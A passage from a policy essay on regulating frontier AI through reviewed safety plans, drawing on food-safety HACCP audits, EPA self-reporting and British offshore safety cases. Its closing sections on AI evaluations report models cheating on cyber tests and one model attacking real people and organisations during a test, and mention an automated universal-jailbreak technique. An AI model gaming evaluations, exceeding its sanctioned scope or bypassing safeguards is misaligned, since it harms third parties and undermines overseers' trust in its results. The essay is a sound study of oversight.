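The last remedy is to penalize firms less for problems they report themselves. Coglianese and Lazer note that American officials have tried to assure firms that they will generally not use the firms' own environmental audits against them. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy has allowed the agency to waive much or all of the part of a fine that reflects the violation's seriousness if the firm finds, promptly reports and corrects the violation itself. The agency can still recover any money the firm saved by breaking the law, and the policy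 excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

Firms may disclose only their minor violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico examined disclosures under the EPA's self-audit policy in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) and found that the typical one concerned a fairly minor violation, such as a missing report. An AI regulator that offered similar terms might receive many reports of harmless web forms and very few of serious break-ins.

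The developer's sum explains why. An amnesty can cancel a fine, but it can't cancel a 30-day delay, because the delay is what makes the release safe. Suppose again that the delay costs $300 million. A developer that reports the danger pays no fine and accepts the delay. If the developer hides it, there is a probability q that the regulator finds out, imposes a fine F and orders the same delay. Reporting is cheaper for the developer only if

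q × (F + 300) > 300.

To deter developers from hiding dangers, the fine must exceed $1.2 billion if the regulator would find one hidden danger in five, but $200 million is enough if it would find three in five. If the fine were about as large as the EU AI Act allows for a company with €10 billion in turnover, the regulator would have to find more than half of what developers hide.

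## What the regulator must be able to do

A developer that hides a danger is betting that the regulator won't find it. The regulator's chance of finding it depends at least as much on the regulator's staff as on the statute.

Judging a plan takes more skill than checking a number, mainly because the plan may leave out a hazard. An inspector can check a cooking temperature with a thermometer, but nothing in the plan will show that a hazard is missing. Coglianese and Lazer add that the conditions that favour management-based regulation also make plans hard to judge. Firms too varied for a single technical rule are also too varied for a single definition of good management.

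A regulator of plans therefore needs to be able to:

- read a hazard analysis critically and notice what is missing;
- see the data behind it, such as temperature logs or an AI agent's transcripts;
- repeat the tests on which the firm's conclusions depend;
- reject a plan that isn't good enough;
- stop the activity while the firm fixes the problem.

The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* treats a regulator's legal authority, budget, time and freedom to hire as factors in choosing between kinds of rules. American food agencies adopted HACCP before they had the staff for it, and government auditors recorded the results.

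### Seafood inspections

The FDA inspected seafood plants about once every four years before HACCP and aimed for once a year afterwards. *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001), an audit by GAO, which examines federal agencies for Congress, looked closely at the three districts that produced the most seafood. Inspectors chose one or two products at each plant, but in 48% of inspections the line was idle and they saw only its paperwork. Under the FDA's manual, they were supposed to go back and watch the line running, but they generally didn't because the districts had too few inspectors.

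The FDA didn't have a complete list of seafood plants. It didn't require most of them to register, and it looked for them in places such as the Yellow Pages, newspapers and consumer complaints. Its inventory included 250 fishing vessels that had to follow HACCP, but an official in one district thought 400 to 800 vessels there might be processing fish on board.

In 1999, the FDA inspected 2,470 seafood products that needed a HACCP plan. Plants had no plan for 542 of them, and 1,080 of the plans for the other 1,928 had serious deficiencies. So almost three years after the rule took effect, only about a third of the products had a plan without serious deficiencies. The FDA replied that its grading was strict, since a plan had to get all five of its main parts right. That is fair, but some of the faults were basic, and 40% of plans for cooked, ready-to-eat seafood did not set adequate limits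 for time and temperature.

The agency was also slow to act on what it found. It aimed to approve warning letters within 15 working days, but in 2000 approval took an average of 73 days.

### Meat inspectors who couldn't judge the plans

FSIS, the meat and poultry inspectorate, had a big advantage over the FDA because its inspectors were already in the plants. About 4,100 of them oversaw HACCP at roughly 5,000 plants. But GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002) reports that FSIS knew from the start that its inspectors lacked the skills to evaluate the science in a HACCP plan, and did not expect them to do so.

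FSIS reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001. It found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. FSIS had picked most of these plants because they had failed tests for Salmonella or other bacteria, so the figures don't describe a typical plant, but they show how poor a plan could be even with a government inspector on the premises. Fifteen of the 47 plants had not listed the bacterium that prompted their review as a likely hazard. One slaughterhouse had identified a biological hazard in arriving animals and named the government's inspection as the control.

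Inspectors did hardly better at ordinary plants. FSIS examined random samples of plants in three districts and found that inspectors had failed to record basic deficiencies at 91% of them. Across the country, 55% of plants had no recorded HACCP violations in fiscal year 2001. This surprised FSIS officials, who had never analysed a full year of the data, and one told GAO that there are no perfect plants. A clean record could mean that the plant was good or that its inspector didn't know what to look for. At ten plants where the in-depth reviews found serious problems, inspectors had recorded no HACCP violations in the previous 12 months.

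FSIS began hiring specialists who could judge the science. By May 2002 it had 32 and thought it might need 500. The two in the Alameda district in California would have taken at least four years to review its roughly 500 plants. The five in Albany, New York, had more than 800 plants and expected to need another two to five years. Coglianese and Lazer point out that such a queue leaves firms either locked into old plans or operating for years under new ones that nobody has reviewed. If AI developers faced a queue of even one year, officials would be reading plans for models the developers had already replaced.

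The specialists were useful when they did arrive. In one district they reviewed 59 plants, starting with those that seemed to have problems. FSIS then suspended inspection at three plants, threatened action against 17 and told 24 to reassess their plans.

Suspending inspection should close a plant, but FSIS usually put its suspensions on hold, often on the same day, so the plant could keep operating while it fixed the problem. FSIS guidance allowed 90 days for this, but the average was ten months in the three districts where GAO examined enforcement files.

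### Later audits and the Boar's Head outbreak

GAO later found that by 2004 the FDA was inspecting more foreign seafood firms. But in January 2025, GAO's *Food Safety* reported that the FDA had not met its required targets for food inspections since 2018 and that officials wanted more inspectors. The agency also had no goals or measures for judging whether its inspections made food safer. That audit covers food inspections in general, so it doesn't show whether the review of HACCP plans has improved.

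In 2024, meat from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused a Listeria outbreak that killed ten people. According to the trade publication Meat+Poultry, inspectors had recorded 69 violations there in the year to 2 August 2024. FSIS (2025) responded by reviewing its own practices, including inspector training and its oversight of plants where state employees do the inspecting. Unlike many of the inspectors in the 2002 audit, those at Jarratt had noticed and recorded problems. The plant still stayed open until the outbreak, so the weak point seems to have been deciding whether to stop production.

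### Approval before or after work begins

A regulator can approve a plan before the firm uses it, keep the plan on file without approving it, or check it later during an inspection or after an accident. Canada requires fish processors to get their plans approved in advance, while the FDA checks processors' plans afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer think this difference is due to money.

They see more reason for the regulator to get involved early when nobody can specify what a good plan looks like, and when firms have an incentive to write plans without changing what they do. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. Early involvement also lets an experienced regulator give firms free advice, though this matters less for developers, who know more about their models than any official does. The main argument against advance approval is the cost of reviewing many sites, which is a much smaller problem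 with a handful of developers.

Advance approval has other drawbacks. A developer has to wait even when it wants to improve its plan. Officials may be reluctant to admit that a plan they approved was bad. And approval doesn't remove the need for inspections. Coglianese and Lazer note that an occasional visit is enough to check whether a firm has installed refrigeration equipment, but that inspectors may need to be present almost continuously to check whether it keeps surfaces clean. Likewise, an AI regulator could verify in one visit that a developer has built a monitoring system, but it would need frequent visits or constant access to the logs to know whether anyone acts on the alerts.

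### Britain's offshore safety cases

Britain's offshore oil industry has the best-known regime of advance approval. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died.

A government inspector visited the Piper Alpha oil platform the month before it exploded in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the inspections had been too superficial to test how the platform managed safety. He recommended that every operator be required to present a safety case, and that responsibility for regulating offshore safety move from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The government accepted all 106 of the inquiry's recommendations.

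The operator of an installation must describe it, identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, and argue that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In British law, this means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The regulator's specialists question the argument and can ask for more evidence. The operator can't start work until the regulator accepts this safety case, and the regulator must accept a revised case before any major change. The operator must also review the whole case at least every five years and have independent experts check the equipment that prevents disasters. Inspectors go offshore to see whether the crew does what the case describes.

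The National Academies explain that the safety case supplements fixed rules for hazards that engineers understand well, and covers the risks that those rules miss. The safety case also suits an industry made up mostly of large companies. When the American pipeline regulator extended a similar planning duty to local gas networks, it affected hundreds of smaller utilities. Many complained that the duty was impractical for their small engineering departments and preferred prescriptive rules.

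Assessing a safety case takes specialists in wells, structures, fires and explosions, so the regime is expensive to run. HSE recovers much of the cost by charging operators for the hours its staff spend on assessment and inspection. HSE therefore gets money from the firms it judges, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did under the old system. But an oil company can't choose a more lenient regulator, and it must pay whether or not HSE accepts its case.

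The regime has serious critics. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected the maintenance of safety-critical equipment on nearly 100 installations and found widespread weaknesses, even though the installations' safety cases had been accepted. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review was harsher. It examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and found that the aircraft's safety case was little more than paperwork. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left many hazards unresolved.

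Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at MIT, argued in 2011 that an engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. A regulator can partly correct this bias by assigning someone to argue the opposite, but that person needs to know the system nearly as well as its designers do.

### Safety cases for AI models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began work on safety cases for AI in 2024. It defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context". A safety case for using a model in a sealed laboratory would therefore not justify giving the same model access to the internet.

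The simplest kind of case is an inability argument, for which AISI published a template in November 2024. The developer sets out how someone could use the model to cause serious harm, for example by breaking into a company's network. It then picks test tasks that are no harder than the steps an attacker would need, and shows that the model fails them. Finally, it has to show that its testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. If all this holds, the developer doesn't need safeguards against that harm, because the model can't cause it.

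When the model becomes able to do the tasks, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from misusing the ability. AISI published an example of such an argument in 2025. This kind of argument is more fragile, because one clever attacker can defeat it. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that worked against the best-defended systems. It produces "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. A reviewer with a tool like this can test a claim about safeguards instead of just reading it.

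### The November 2026 test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument about hacking for GPT-6.2 Astra because it had rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help.

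AISI checked that rating independently. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had built the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger defences than an earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in.

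GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the earlier, weakly defended network, and AISI recorded three successes in its ten attempts. Twelve runs are enough to suggest a high success rate, because a model with a true rate below 78% would have less than about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

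The result supports OpenAI's rating and shows that a state evaluator can repeat a developer's key test and reach its own conclusion. OpenAI had already given its model the most alarming rating, which it had little reason to exaggerate. The same test would be more valuable for a model that its developer had rated safe.

AISI's result has clear limits. It switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which was the right way to measure ability, but the test therefore doesn't show whether the safeguards work. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start.

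AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network, but all 12 runs together probably cost only around $2,000, based on a median of $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last a lot longer. Because the model succeeded every time, AISI can't use the network to distinguish it from a stronger successor and will need a harder one.

Running dangerous tests also creates hazards for the tester. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during one of AISI's exercises, and the institute has since tightened its testing security. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A regulator that repeats developers' tests therefore needs its own hazard analysis and staff who read the transcripts as well as the scores.

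### How many reviewers frontier AI would need

Coglianese and Lazer's figures from 2003 put more than 25,000 sites under PSM and more than 15,000 under RMP, the two chemical safety rules. Frontier AI has only a few companies. Suppose a regulator oversees five developers, each of which produces a major model every two months, and a thorough review takes 60 staff-days. The yearly load is

5 × 6 × 60 = 1,800 staff-days,

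and if each reviewer has 200 working days a year, the regulator needs nine full-time reviewers. The other rows below apply the same 60 days to one review per site per year.

| Regime | Reviews a year | Staff-days | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | 30 | 1,800 | 9 |
| Meat and poultry HACCP | 5,000 | 300,000 | 1,500 |
| RMP | 15,000 | 900,000 | 4,500 |
| PSM | 25,000 | 1,500,000 | 7,500 |

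The 60 days are a guess, and a small food plant would need far fewer. But reviewing every plan in advance, which is impossible for chemical plants, looks quite feasible for frontier AI.

Nine reviewers are too few, though, because that number leaves out models that a developer uses internally and may never release. If there is one of these for every released model, the regulator needs 18 reviewers. The number also leaves out the work of building tests. If ten people spend five months building a network like Zero Energy and the regulator needs two such networks a year, that adds about eight people, for a total of 26.

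Reviews also won't arrive at an even pace. If all five developers finish a model in the same week, nine reviewers will need 33 working days, or almost seven weeks, to clear the queue. Nine spare reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, which is less than one company would lose from half a day's delay at the $10 million a day assumed earlier. A levy on developers, like HSE's charges, could pay for them.

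Finding qualified staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Few researchers can read a frontier developer's risk report and spot a missing hazard, and most of those who can probably work for a developer or could earn more at one. A regulator that hires from the companies gets people who know where to look, but they may be judging former colleagues or hoping to go back. Government pay scales and slow recruitment make hiring harder, which is why the National Academies count flexible hiring as part of a regulator's capability.

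The regulator also has to know which models developers are using internally. A developer can use its strongest model for research for months before announcing it, and an agency that relied on launch announcements would miss the model during that time. Developers would have to be required to register large training runs and important internal uses, and the regulator would need some way to check the register against computing records.

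### The bodies that now oversee AI

No existing body combines strong testing skills with the power to act on the results.

| Body | See the data | Repeat tests | Reject a plan | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand it | Can demand access | Yes, through the Commission | Yes, through the Commission |
| UK AISI | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
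| California | Incident reports and published documents | No | No | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | No |

AISI has the strongest public record of testing. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and about 100 by 2025, with a budget of around £66 million a year. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, or about 15 a year. That is half the number in the calculation above, and many of those studies were probably narrower than a review of a whole safety plan. Its staff also do research and advise the government, so only some of them would be available for reviews.

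But AISI is not a regulator. In September 2025, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and a company that disliked its findings could give it less access next time. AISI has recently tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own models internally. An inspector of safety plans would want to see these systems too, but the testing would be more reassuring if developers were required to allow it.

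The EU AI Office has the legal powers that AISI lacks. In 2024 the European Commission planned to give it more than 140 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and people who promote European AI, and the office also has to help apply the rest of the AI Act. The number who can find the flaws in a frontier developer's hazard analysis is certainly much smaller.

The American center, part of the Commerce Department, started with less. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024. The center can do more with its resources by working with others. In July 2026, it and AISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Sharing tests makes sense for regulators too, because several governments can use a network that takes five months to build. They would have to keep the network's design secret, since a developer that knew the design could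 train a model to pass or fail.

The American states are furthest behind. In California, neither the emergency management agency nor the attorney general's office specialises in testing AI models. New York's new office will compete for the same few experts as the UK, the EU, the US federal government and the developers.
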